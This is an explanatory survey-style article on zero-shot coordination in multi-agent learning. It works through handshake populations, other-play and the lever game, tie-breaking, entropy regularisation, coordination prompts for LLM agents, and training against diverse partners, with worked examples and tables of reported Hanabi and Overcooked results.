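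A population is socially intelligent if every member is consistent and any two are compatible. Suppose two players each earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both matching choices are Nash equilibria, so consistent players could settle on either. Compatible players must each earn close to 2.

External regret was a poor measure of the agent's own success, but is more useful as a condition on the partner. A grim-trigger partner that steps aside forever while the agent keeps right earns 0.6 per round when it could have earned 1, so it is not consistent. The late-rewarding partner is also not consistent, because it keeps playing at random even if the agent repeats one action forever.

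But consistency also excludes tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating there always leads to external regret. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, so two players who always defect count as compatible. These assumptions suit coordination problems much better than dilemmas.

Loftin and colleagues measure the agent's success by its altruistic regret, which is what the partner would have earned in the Pareto-efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner, minus what the partner actually earned. In the matching game, altruistic regret per round is the share of rounds in which the players fail to match. In other games, an agent that always yields to its partner may have low regret while earning little itself. Loftin and colleagues expect that in practical joint tasks, an outcome that is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too.

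### Why neither assumption is enough alone

Consistent players can settle into a poor routine. In the game with A and B, two might choose B every time, since neither gains by switching alone. If the whole population does this, even unlimited records of its play contain no example of better play. Loftin and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about patterns of joint play in which neither player would gain by switching to a constant action. For every such pattern, however wasteful, some pair of learners with low external regret settles into it. The agent could try to lead its partner to A, but it doesn't know whether the partner would like that.

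This argument is more convincing about what the records lack than about what the agent could learn during play. A partner with a regret limit of 0.02 per round can give up only 20 points in total over 1,000 rounds, so if the agent keeps repeating one action, the partner must soon show which reply it prefers.

Compatibility alone requires members to do well with each other but doesn't limit how they treat outsiders. They may punish an outsider's first mistake forever, in which case the agent has to imitate a member perfectly for the whole game. With N actions and T rounds, the number of possible histories grows as N^(2T), which is about 10^60 for two actions and 100 rounds.

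### A handshake that outsiders don't know

Even a population that meets both assumptions can shut out a newcomer. Loftin and colleagues describe members who share a handshake, a sequence of moves through which they tell each other their types. They play in three stages:

1. For the first k rounds, each member makes the moves that signal its type.
2. If the handshake succeeds, both play the equilibrium that the population has agreed on for those two types.
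3. If it fails, or if a member's regret later comes too close to the limit, that member switches to a standard learning rule for the rest of the game. The rule shifts towards actions that would have done well so far.

Members are compatible because their handshakes succeed, and consistent because the learning rule keeps their external regret low with any partner. But an outsider who gets the handshake wrong faces only the learning rule, and may never find out what the partner wants. Loftin and colleagues conclude that the outsider's altruistic regret can then reach 1 per round, the highest possible value.

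That figure seems too pessimistic as a general claim. The proof covers an agent that guesses the partner's type wrongly and keeps acting on that guess, but not one that tries different actions and watches the replies. In the matching game, where both players want the same thing, a failed handshake need not matter in the long run, because the agent can repeat one action and a consistent partner has to start matching it. A failed handshake therefore does lasting harm only if the agent cannot tell what the partner wants.

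An agent can also learn the handshake from records of earlier games. Suppose that every k-round history is equally likely, and that the records contain M different ones. The agent then faces an unfamiliar history with probability 1 − M/N^(2k). If it has to guess its k moves, it gets them all right with probability 1/N^k. The chance of failure is therefore

(1 − 1/N^k) × (1 − M/N^(2k))

To keep this at or below d, the agent must have seen at least

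M = N^(2k) × (1 − d × N^k/(N^k − 1))

different histories. For a failure rate of 10%, this gives:

| Actions | Handshake length | Possible histories | Histories the agent must have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 64 | 57 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,024 | 919 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 943,616 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 899,900 |

The number of recorded games has to be larger still, because some histories will repeat. If all 1,024 histories are equally likely, it takes about 2,330 games on average to see 919 different ones.

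The agent needs nearly all the histories because the calculation assumes that it can infer nothing about the rest from those it has seen. If members signalled their types in binary, the agent could work out the rule from a few examples. With an arbitrary handshake, it is worse off than someone guessing a password, because it gets only one attempt with each partner.

### Imitating the opening, then committing

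In a strategy Loftin and colleagues call imitate-then-commit, the agent imitates a member for only the first m rounds, then relies on the partner's consistency. This requires consistency over all T rounds, and it requires members to have reached a good average payoff together by round m.

1. For each type and history in the records, the agent learns how often members chose each action. If it meets a history that isn't there, it chooses at random.
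2. It plays this way for m rounds and records the moves of both players.
3. It picks one of those m rounds at random and notes the partner's action j in that round. It then works out how often it played each of its own actions when the partner played j.
4. It plays its actions with those fixed odds until the end of the game, whatever the partner does.

Suppose two walkers, an agent and its partner, successfully alternate between left and right for their first 50 meetings. The agent picks one of those meetings at random and from then on keeps to the side they both took in it. A consistent partner will learn to keep to the same side.

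The general argument is short. Let z(j) be the share of the opening in which the partner played j, and x_j the agent's odds of each action in those rounds. Write u(x, b) for what the partner earns by playing b against x. Then

Σ z(j) × max over b of u(x_j, b) ≥ Σ z(j) × u(x_j, j)

The left-hand side is the partner's average payoff when it plays a best response to the agent's commitment, and the right-hand side is its payoff per round in the opening. A partner who best-responds therefore earns at least as much on average after the opening as during it.

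With K recorded games and n possible types, Loftin and colleagues prove that altruistic regret per round is on average at most

2δ + D + (1 + 2(T − m)/T) × ε

D is the cost of imperfect imitation. It is at most m, and otherwise equals

N^(2(m+1)) × n × m² × log K / K

The exponent depends on the length of the opening, not the whole game. With two actions, two types and a five-round opening, about 36 million recorded games reduce D to 0.1. If the same formula were applied to an entire 1,000-round game, the number of games required would have more than 600 digits.

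But the opening may have to be much longer than the handshake, because members must have a good average payoff by round m, counting the handshake. If members earn nothing during a five-round handshake and the permitted shortfall is 0.1 per round, the opening must last 50 rounds. The required number of games under the formula is then more than 10^37. In practice the agent would probably need far fewer. Members who have finished their handshake play the agreed equilibrium, so most of the histories included in the formula never occur.

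Some regret may remain no matter how many records the agent has. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and a 50-round opening in a 1,000-round game, the bound is still about 0.17 per round.

The partner's consistency is also measured over the whole game, not just the rounds after the commitment. The two walkers who alternated earned 50 points in the opening, while keeping to one side would have earned 25. This 25-point surplus means the partner can miss 25 meetings after the agent commits and still have no external regret. The missed meetings add a loss of 0.025 points per round over 1,000 rounds, but 0.25 over 100. The published bound doesn't include this loss, so the bound is safest to use only when the opening is a small part of the game.

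The records must include both players' types as well as their moves, but few records of people working together include what each person privately wanted. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) poses the same kind of problem for conversational agents that learn by watching members of a population interact. A conversation may reveal more about preferences than a list of moves does, but someone still has to infer them.

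Finally, the partner must keep adapting after the agent commits. The agent itself stops adapting at that point, so it is not consistent. If both walkers use imitate-then-commit after alternating in the opening, there is a one-half probability that they commit to different sides and collide at every remaining meeting.

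## The case for assuming partners trained in the same way

Two agents that both use imitate-then-commit can fail together because neither designer planned for a partner built the same way. Hu and colleagues instead start from the assumption that the partner's designer faces the same problem and can adopt the same training method. Designers should therefore choose a method whose agents work well together even when separate teams train them.

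### The lever game

In Hu and colleagues' lever game, two players get a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Each self-play run settles at random on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, while every other-play run settles on the tenth.

The agent's expected score with each kind of partner is:

| Partner | Agent pulls one of the nine | Agent pulls the tenth |
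|---|---|---|
| Picks at random among all ten | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Trained by self-play in a separate run | 0.11 | 0 |
| Trained by other-play | 0 | 0.90 |

A designer can choose the tenth lever without being sure that the partner was trained with other-play. Suppose the partner was trained with other-play with probability r and with self-play otherwise. The tenth lever then has the higher expected reward when 0.9r > (1 − r)/9, which is true when r is above about 11%.

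Assuming a rational partner doesn't lead a player to choose the tenth lever. In a cognitive hierarchy that starts from a random player, a level-1 player prefers any of the other nine levers, because each has an expected payoff of 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the tenth. A level-2 player then has no reason to switch to the tenth. Hu and colleagues tried such hierarchies on a harder game and got poor cross-play scores. They write that this was unsurprising in hindsight, since the approach has to fail in the lever game.

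### How other-play uses symmetry

A symmetry of a game is a way of renaming its states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, which gives 9! = 362,880 of them. Let J be the expected score of a pair of policies and Φ the set of symmetries. Other-play looks for the pair (π₁, π₂) that maximises

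J_OP(π₁, π₂) = average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the second policy after renaming. Suppose both policies always pull the third lever. Renaming moves the second player to each of the nine levers equally often, so the pair scores 1/9. No renaming moves the tenth lever, so a pair that meets there scores 0.9. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability p, the objective is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1. Other-play would still choose this lever if it paid 0.12, because that is more than 1/9.

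The training program gives each player its own random renaming at the start of every game, so the players can't learn a convention that depends on a shared name.

Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other equilibrium between training methods scores higher. Without shared names, there is no basis for a training method to favor one renamed version of a policy over another, so it must produce all versions equally often. Other-play finds the policy that scores best under this restriction.

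Self-play is also an equilibrium in the lever game, since no reply earns more than 1/9 on average when the partner's choice among the nine levers is unknown. The designers therefore have to coordinate on a method. This is easier than coordinating on a lever, because the payoffs favour one method but none of the nine levers.

Other-play can't create a feature that distinguishes between options if the game has none. If two walkers meet once and can only keep left or right, other-play has each choose a side with equal probability, so they collide half the time.

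The harder game was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give one another limited hints. The maximum score is 25, and the five colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
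| Standard method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard method with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play. But the extra task of predicting whether a card was playable, used alone, improved cross-play more than other-play did, so symmetry was not the only cause of poor cross-play.

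Twenty members of a board game club also played with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The argument from shared training doesn't cover human partners, so the result suggests that avoiding arbitrary conventions is useful more widely, though this was a small test on one game.

### When several policies are equally good

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the problem of designers who share no names for the parts of a game. In a label-free coordination game, each designer receives a copy of the game with its names scrambled at random, trains a pair of policies on that copy, and keeps one. The kept policies then play together in the original game. The label-free coordination problem is to find one learning algorithm to recommend to every designer.

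Other-play doesn't always solve it. Hu and colleagues assumed in their proof that only one policy pair maximises the objective, but Treutlein and colleagues give a game with two. The players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 for matching and lose 1 for a mismatch, and after the first round they see each other's choice. They have no way to tell the levers apart, so both start at random. If they match, they share a reference point and can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. After a mismatch, neither player has a reason to be the one who switches, so both choose at random again.

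Two players who both repeat or both switch score 0.5 on average. They average 0 in the first round and score 1 in the second in the half of games where their first choices matched. If one repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5. If separate runs learn the two policies equally often, the average cross-play score is therefore 0, the same as for players who choose at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may also explain why the plain version of other-play scores more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

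Their remedy is other-play with tie-breaking. Each designer trains several other-play policies and ranks them with the same tie-breaking function, which must not depend on the names in the designer's copy of the game. In their experiments, a first step removed the names from each course of play, and a neural network with fixed random weights then turned the result into a number. Each designer kept the policy with the highest average. If repeating and switching are equally common and the function ranks them reliably, training four policies per designer raises the expected score from 0 to about 0.38. With 32 policies, the experimental scores came close to the maximum.

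Treutlein and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for the label-free problem and that it is an equilibrium for all designers to use it. The proof requires every designer to have the same tie-breaking function, though that function can be arbitrary.

The two-round game also shows how players can build a convention during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with a similar need. After seven rounds of pointing, two players must privately choose the same one of five cards, and each player has its own scrambled layout. Other-play prevents habits such as "always pick green", but it gives the players no way to agree on a card, and random choices match only one time in five.

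Benintendi and colleagues give each agent a map of its partner's visual attention from the previous round, translated into the agent's own layout. Training then encourages the agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. This method had the highest cross-play scores of those they tested, in the card game and in two more complex games.

Players who could see each other's pointing would need only a simple rule. After a mismatch, each chooses at random between the two cards just indicated, and after a match both stay with that card. They fail only if they mismatch on the first choice and on all seven that follow, including the private one, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.6%. The rule doesn't refer to any colour or position, but both designers have to adopt it and let their agents see the pointing. The attention map also has to be built into both agents.

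### When designers have different versions of the game

Label-free coordination scrambles the names each agent uses but assumes that all agents have the same underlying game. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that to meet this assumption, designers who train agents in simulation would need identical simulators, which in practice means agreeing on the details or sharing code. Rescue robots from different manufacturers, for example, may have different sensors and models of the same disaster site.

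Small differences between two designers' copies of the game can matter near a point where the best policy changes. Suppose the tenth lever pays about 1/9, but its payoff is 0.12 in one designer's copy and 0.10 in the other's. If each designer uses their own copy, other-play makes the first agent choose the tenth lever and the second choose one of the other nine, so they never match.

In noisy zero-shot coordination, each agent receives its own imperfect description of the game but has to play the true one. Anwar and colleagues reduce this to ordinary zero-shot coordination by building a larger game, in which the true game is a hidden part of the state and each agent's description is private information, like a hand of cards. Existing methods such as other-play then apply without modification. The agents train on many games, seeing only the noisy descriptions, and learn to allow for errors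 in their own description and their partner's. Anwar and colleagues report that agents trained this way can coordinate well with new partners.

The designers still have to share knowledge of how likely each true game is and how errors enter each agent's description. This is less than sharing an exact copy of the game, but two competing firms may know little about the errors in each other's simulators.

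### Finding the symmetries, or training without them

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is easy to write for Hanabi's colours but may be hard for a traffic junction. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) shows how to learn the list from play. The list can include any renaming that preserves the expected score of policies, even if it changes the rules in other ways. This wider set led to significantly better zero-shot coordination than exact symmetries. The method's success depends heavily on which policies the designer uses to learn the symmetries, so designers who start from different policies might learn different lists.

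The method in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) does not need a list of symmetries. Training methods often add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, to keep agents exploring. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training reaches the same pair of policies from any starting point, and that this pair treats symmetric options alike. After training, each agent plays the action its policy makes most likely.

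In one example, two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. They earn 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play runs settle on the first or the second action, and average 0 in cross-play. With a large entropy bonus, each player is equally likely to choose the first and the second, so the gains and losses from those actions cancel. The third action always earns 1, so it becomes the most likely choice.

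In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight on the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play stayed near 24.5. With four players, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. Agents trained with different weights also worked well together if the weights were high and close to each other, so designers who use this method may not need to agree on an exact weight.

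But the method fails in the lever game. A large bonus makes both players nearly random. With a nearly random partner, each of the nine levers earns about 0.10 and the tenth earns about 0.09. Training therefore favors the nine over the tenth, and the agents earn about 0.11 in cross-play instead of 0.9.

Forkel and colleagues describe a related failure in a game about a cat and a dog. The first player sees which animal is present and can turn a light on, leave it off, give up points to show the animal to the second player, or end the game for 1 point. The second player then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong, or ends the game for 1 point. If the players haven't agreed on what the light means, the best plan is to show the animal. When this uses up 3 points, high-entropy training can find the plan, which earns 7. When it uses up 8, the plan still earns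 2, but the second player guesses too randomly during training to make it worthwhile, so the first player learns to end the game for 1 point. In the cooperative game Yokai, the bonus needed to align separate runs was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

The proof also covers less than it first did, because Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in the part about training in ordinary finite steps. They now present that part as a conjecture.

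### Whether a shared method is itself a convention

If designers can agree to use other-play before their agents meet, a critic may ask why they can't also agree to have the agents choose the third lever. Both agreements are prior coordination, which the problem was supposed to exclude.

The usual reply is that players agree on a training method before they know the task. The *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (2021), which covers another training method, lists the steps: the players agree on a method, learn what the task is, train separately, and then play together. An agreement about levers doesn't help if the task turns out to be a card game, but a published method can apply to both. Designers need only one such agreement, and a newcomer can follow it without negotiating with anyone.

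Tie-breaking weakens this reply, because a random seed is also short, public and usable in many games. Treutlein and colleagues accept that a central authority could recommend a seed, but think this defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination. They would let designers share only general ideas that people might think of independently, such as repeating a choice that has already worked. They admit that the distinction between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

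Their stricter rule can also lower the score. In another of their games, one player has an extra task, which distinguishes the two. Other-play uses this difference to decide who changes levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues find the choice of player arbitrary and would prefer both players to choose at random, though this makes a match in the next round less likely. An authority that can publish an arbitrary rule therefore has good reason to do so, but designers without such an authority must rely on ideas that others are likely to share.

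The main evidence that designers can share a method without sharing code comes from Wolski and colleagues. They trained 22 variants of other-play and discarded the 11 that scored poorly even in self-play. The remaining variants worked together about as well as separate runs of a single variant did. This result applies to teams that have each built a competent version of the same method, but not to teams that choose different methods, whose agents often fail together.

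For language models, the shared method can be a short piece of text. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, propose that developers add the same "coordination-friendly definition" to their agents' prompts. Their hand-written version rejects any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could be reversed. In their test, a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing the animal reduces the reward by 5, models from different developers often assumed opposite meanings for the light when they didn't have the text. With the text in their prompts, they consistently showed the animal and earned 5.

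The text also reduced failures between copies of the same model, in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It was less useful for agents that write a complete policy as code, where it closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games. It could also make agents too cautious, so that they kept choosing the safe option in games where players had to form a convention during play.

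Hayler and colleagues also tested agents without this text, telling them that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then paid to show the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing from the signal.

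## The case for training against many kinds of partner

A shared training method doesn't help with people, or with machines whose designers chose another method. Many researchers therefore train an agent with a varied set of partners, hoping it will learn to recognise a new partner's convention and respond well. The impossibility results don't rule this out for a limited class of partners. The designer determines that class by choosing the training partners, and recent methods differ mainly in how the partners are chosen.

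### A best response for every partner

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, start from the coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best response to every partner. A coverage set remains one when policies are added, so the set of all policies is a coverage set. Removing any policy from a minimum coverage set leaves some partner without a best response in the set.

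Such a set can be small even when there are infinitely many possible partners. For one round of the matching game, it contains the N policies that each play a single action. A partner who plays action 3 with probability 0.6 and one who always plays it have the same best response, so the agent needs to practise with only one of them. Rahman and colleagues propose choosing training partners so that there is at least one for each policy in a minimum coverage set.

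### How L-BRDiv finds training partners

Nobody can work out a best response to infinitely many partners one at a time, so Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, approximates the set. The designer chooses a number K, and the algorithm trains K agent policies and K partner policies in pairs. Write u(i, j) for the score of agent policy i with partner j. L-BRDiv makes the total of the paired scores u(i, i) as high as possible, subject to two constraints for all i ≠ j:

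u(j, i) + τ ≤ u(i, i)

u(i, j) + τ ≤ u(i, i)

Each partner must do better with its own agent policy than with any other, and each agent policy must do better with its own partner than with any other. The small margin τ prevents two pairs from being copies of each other. Training works as follows:

1. Start with random policies and give each constraint a multiplier, a weight that sets the penalty for breaking it. Four pairs have 24 multipliers.
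2. Pick an agent policy and a partner at random and let them play.
3. Update a network that estimates the score of every pairing.
4. If the two belong together, adjust both to raise their score. If not, adjust them to lower it, by more when the relevant multipliers are larger.
5. From time to time, raise the multipliers of broken constraints and lower the others, but never below zero.
6. Keep the K partners and train one new agent with all of them.

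Earlier methods pursued adversarial diversity, which rewards high scores within pairs and subtracts a fixed multiple of the scores between pairs. One of Rahman and colleagues' games shows how this can go wrong. Two players each walk to one of four corners, and their joint reward depends on where they end up:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
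| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A coverage set needs all four corners. Four pairs that each use a different corner score 36 in total within pairs and 48 across the 12 mismatched pairings. If two pairs use A and two use B, both totals are 40, which is higher within pairs and lower across them. Adversarial diversity therefore scores the duplicates higher whatever the fixed multiple, and the agent never practises with a partner who walks to C or D. L-BRDiv's constraints rule out the duplicates because a partner at A does equally well with both agent policies that go there. They allow the four different corners, where the members of each pair score at least 8 together and at most 6 with anyone else.

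L-BRDiv was the only one of three methods to find all four corners. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting the objects, it found four orders in one run and five in each of the others. Agents trained with its partners scored clearly higher than the alternatives in three of four games. The test partners in the corner games followed simple scripts, such as walking to the nearest corner, or to corner A with probability 0.55. None of them responded to the agent's moves, so these results are evidence only about partners that don't adapt.

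### Partners that sabotage everyone else

A partner trained to score badly with the wrong teammate can learn to detect such a teammate and then ruin the game. L-BRDiv does not prevent this. Rahman and colleagues avoided it in their experiments by hiding the teammate's actions from the training partners.

Wang and colleagues study the problem in a five-round game with actions H, T and S. The players earn 1 if they match on H or T and 0 if one plays H and the other T. If either plays S, they lose 1 and the game ends. Take an agent that opens with T and then copies its partner's last move:

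| Partner | Best response earns | Agent earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays H | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Plays H until the agent plays T, then S | 5 | −1 | 6 |

H is the right move with both partners, and the agent is ready to play it after one round. But a program that generates partners to maximise the agent's regret selects the saboteur, a grim-trigger partner. The agent can learn little from it because a single wrong move ends the game.

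Requiring partners to be competent from the start of the game does not remove the saboteur. Suppose the generator adds to regret λ times the score that the partner achieves with its best response. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting partner then scores at least

λ/(λ + 1) × (highest possible score) + 1/(λ + 1) × (lowest score any partner can inflict on the agent)

with its best response. With λ = 4 in this game, the minimum is 3.8. The saboteur scores 5, so it passes easily.

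ROTATE, Wang and colleagues' method from 2025, also examines positions in the middle of the game. After the agent has played T, the best possible teammate can still earn 4 with the partner who always plays H, but only −1 with the saboteur. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train a new partner together with a best response to it. Reward the partner for the agent's regret, and for the score its best response could still reach. Measure both from positions that arise in play with the agent and with the best response.
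2. Add this partner to a store of all earlier ones, and train the agent with partners drawn from the store at random.

In the five-round game, a partner trained to maximise regret only from the start of the game almost always played S in over a third of the 341 possible positions, while ROTATE's partner almost never did. Wang and colleagues then tested agents with 9 to 13 unseen partners per task, in a foraging task and five kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver soup together. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, a kitchen where each player can do all the work alone, the best agent had trained with partners trained only to lower its score.

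The most cooperative training partners were not always the most useful. In one kitchen, agents did best with unseen partners when the weight on competence was moderate, while in the foraging game they kept improving as the weight increased. The designer has to tune this weight without knowing the eventual partners.

ROTATE assumes partners who stay competent in the positions that training reaches and who act only on the current state of the game. A walker who copies the side the agent last chose qualifies only if the state includes that choice. Rahman and colleagues object to excluding saboteurs, because a real teammate might behave like one. Wang and colleagues reply that a teammate acting in good faith would not, but their own example, a robot chef, weakens this reply. It cooks well until someone comes too close, then makes a safety stop that blocks the kitchen for the rest of the session,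 though no one intended sabotage. It seems reasonable to leave most such partners out of training, where they teach the agent little beyond how to play the opening, and to include some of them in tests.

### What a coverage set cannot do

An agent that can play every policy in a coverage set still has to identify which one its partner requires. The three-round matching game with two actions shows how large this second problem can be. The game's eight fixed action sequences, from left-left-left to right-right-right, include a best response, judged from the first move, to each of the 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) deterministic partners.

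The sequence that earns all 3 points with a given partner consists of the partner's opening move, its move after one match, and its move after two matches. Each of the eight sequences does this for 262,144 partners, and all eight are needed. For example, a partner who plays left, left, right whatever happens can be matched three times only by that sequence.

An agent that can play all eight sequences still averages 1.5 points over these partners, like every other policy, because it cannot determine from the moves it has seen which sequence to continue with. Its average regret is therefore also 1.5.

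A narrower class of partners makes coverage useful. Suppose the partner follows a fixed sequence, and every sequence in the class is equally likely:

| Possible partners | Sequences needed | Best average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to one side | 2 | 2.5 |
| Keep to one side or alternate | 4 | 2.0 |
| Follow any fixed sequence | 8 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the partner's opening move settles everything that follows. In the bottom row, it reveals nothing about the next move.

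Repeating the game also helps if the partner starts afresh each time. The agent learns at least one more move of the right sequence from each game in which it misses a match, so at most three games go wrong. Rahman and colleagues' agents have this advantage over agents that meet their partner only once, because they keep a memory across several games with the same partner.

### Recognising the partner in time

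Even when early moves identify the partner, training may not produce an agent that uses this information. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, demonstrate this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, the partner sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The agent either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes for 0 points. It then learns the true number.

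There are 24 ways to assign the four signals to the four numbers. If the numbers are equally likely and the partner sticks to one assignment, an agent can handle all 24 with a single policy. The agent passes when it sees an unfamiliar signal, until it knows three meanings and can infer the fourth. This earns about 13 of the 16 points. Since a good adaptive policy exists, the limit came from training when, as Ni and colleagues enlarged the pool of training partners, the agent trained with the whole pool stopped adapting and settled on one static policy.

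Ni and colleagues address this by training several specialists and a separate way of choosing between them. They first have pairs from the pool swap partners, then measure how similar two pairs are by dividing their combined cross-play scores by their combined self-play scores. On the path, two left-keeping pairs have a similarity of 1, while a left-keeping and a right-keeping pair have a similarity of 0. They then cluster similar pairs and train one specialist for each cluster.

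The agent chooses a specialist using networks that predict the partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. A separate network is trained on each group, and a general one on the whole pool. During the game, the agent switches to the specialist whose group network's predictions are closest to the general network's. The method is named after theory of mind, the psychologists' term for reasoning about others' intentions.

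The agent with specialists matched or beat a single best response to the pool in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when players saw everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, both agents improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the one with specialists improved more.

The method assumes that a new partner resembles one of the groups and that the designer's list of intentions distinguishes the groups from each other. Ni and colleagues used 44 intentions. Replacing them with the game's six basic actions lowered scores only slightly, so the exact list may not matter much in this game. The agent starts every game with a randomly chosen specialist because it has not yet seen its partner play. With three equally common groups, that choice is wrong two times in three.

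### Giving difficult partners more weight

Once the pool is fixed, the designer must decide how often the agent trains with each partner. Villin and colleagues adjust these probabilities during training. They start with equal probabilities, measure how the agent does with each partner, and then raise the probability of those with whom it has the lowest score or the highest regret. The agent improves its policy against the new mix, and the cycle repeats. In the Overcooked experiments, they also kept a 5% chance of drawing a partner at random to keep every estimate up to date.

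Their pool contained ten partners trained in small groups. Each had its own reward, which set how much it cared about the other player's points and how strongly it disliked losses. Villin and colleagues tested the finished agents with this pool and with a second one, built by the same recipe from different random seeds. These are the scores over two kitchens:

| Mix used in training | Average, same pool | Worst, same pool | Average, new pool | Worst, new pool |
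|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts towards lowest scores | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Shifts towards highest regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal probabilities | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |

Shifting the mix of training partners roughly doubled the worst score with new partners. It even raised the average score on the original pool, which sampling partners with equal probability is meant to maximise. This increase suggests that the difficult partners also made training more effective, though each figure comes from only three runs.

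The worst score of the best agent nevertheless fell from 225.3 to 66.0 when the random seeds changed. Villin and colleagues do prove a guarantee for partners outside the pool, but it weakens quickly as games get longer. If every new partner is within a distance ε of a training partner, the agent's worst score can drop by up to

ε × T² × r / 2

where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward in a round. Suppose that walkers meet on 100 mornings, and a new partner's odds of going left differ from those of a training partner by half a percentage point. Then ε is 0.01, and the permitted drop is 50 of the 100 points. The real drop may be much smaller, but the proof protects an agent only if its partners are nearly identical to those in the pool, or if the game is short.

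### Changing the surroundings instead of the partners

A designer can also create variety by changing the task. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent by self-play across many computer-generated layouts. A habit that depends on one kitchen's layout fails in the next, so training favors more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agent coordinated well with unfamiliar people. But Jha and colleagues had little success when they varied the partners as well as the layouts.

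Zhang and colleagues made the combination work. They trained partners separately by self-play on the generated layouts, saved copies from early, middle and late in training, and then trained a new agent with this mixed-skill pool. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's move, so the task encourages the agent to keep track of the partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

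In a foraging task with new partners and new goal locations, the agent trained by self-play earned about half as much as the one trained with the pool. Varied surroundings had therefore not stopped the self-play agents from forming private conventions. In Overcooked, 73 people played short games with six kinds of agent in two kitchens the new agent had never seen. They scored highest with the new agent and rated it the most adaptable. In one example, it delivered an onion to the nearer pot when its partner was skilled, but with a beginner it preferred the pot it could finish filling itself.

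Zhang and colleagues' pool of partners was less varied than the most varied rival pool, whose agent scored lower. The usual measure of variety, the divergence between partners' choices of action, averaged 0.299 over the five standard kitchens for their pool and 0.429 for the rival. This divergence is therefore a poor guide to how useful a pool is. Using the pool assumes partners who learned by self-play on similar layouts and differ in random seed and skill. Every layout shares the same rules, so success in a new kitchen doesn't imply success in a new kind of task.

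State blocking produces some of the same variety without changing the environment. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalize training partners for approaching a chosen state of the game. A partner that would normally walk clockwise round a kitchen may then go anticlockwise. The agent, which isn't told which state is blocked, trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a player picks up a plate, would produce only incompetent partners, so the algorithm estimates how much each block lowers the score and gradually avoids the ones that lower it a lot.

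Kang and colleagues' clearest result comes from a game in which four players start at the centre of a grid and must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to divide the goals:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990.0 | 77.4 |
| Pool of partners from different seeds and stages | 987.0 | 236.3 |
| State blocking | 982.0 | 957.2 |

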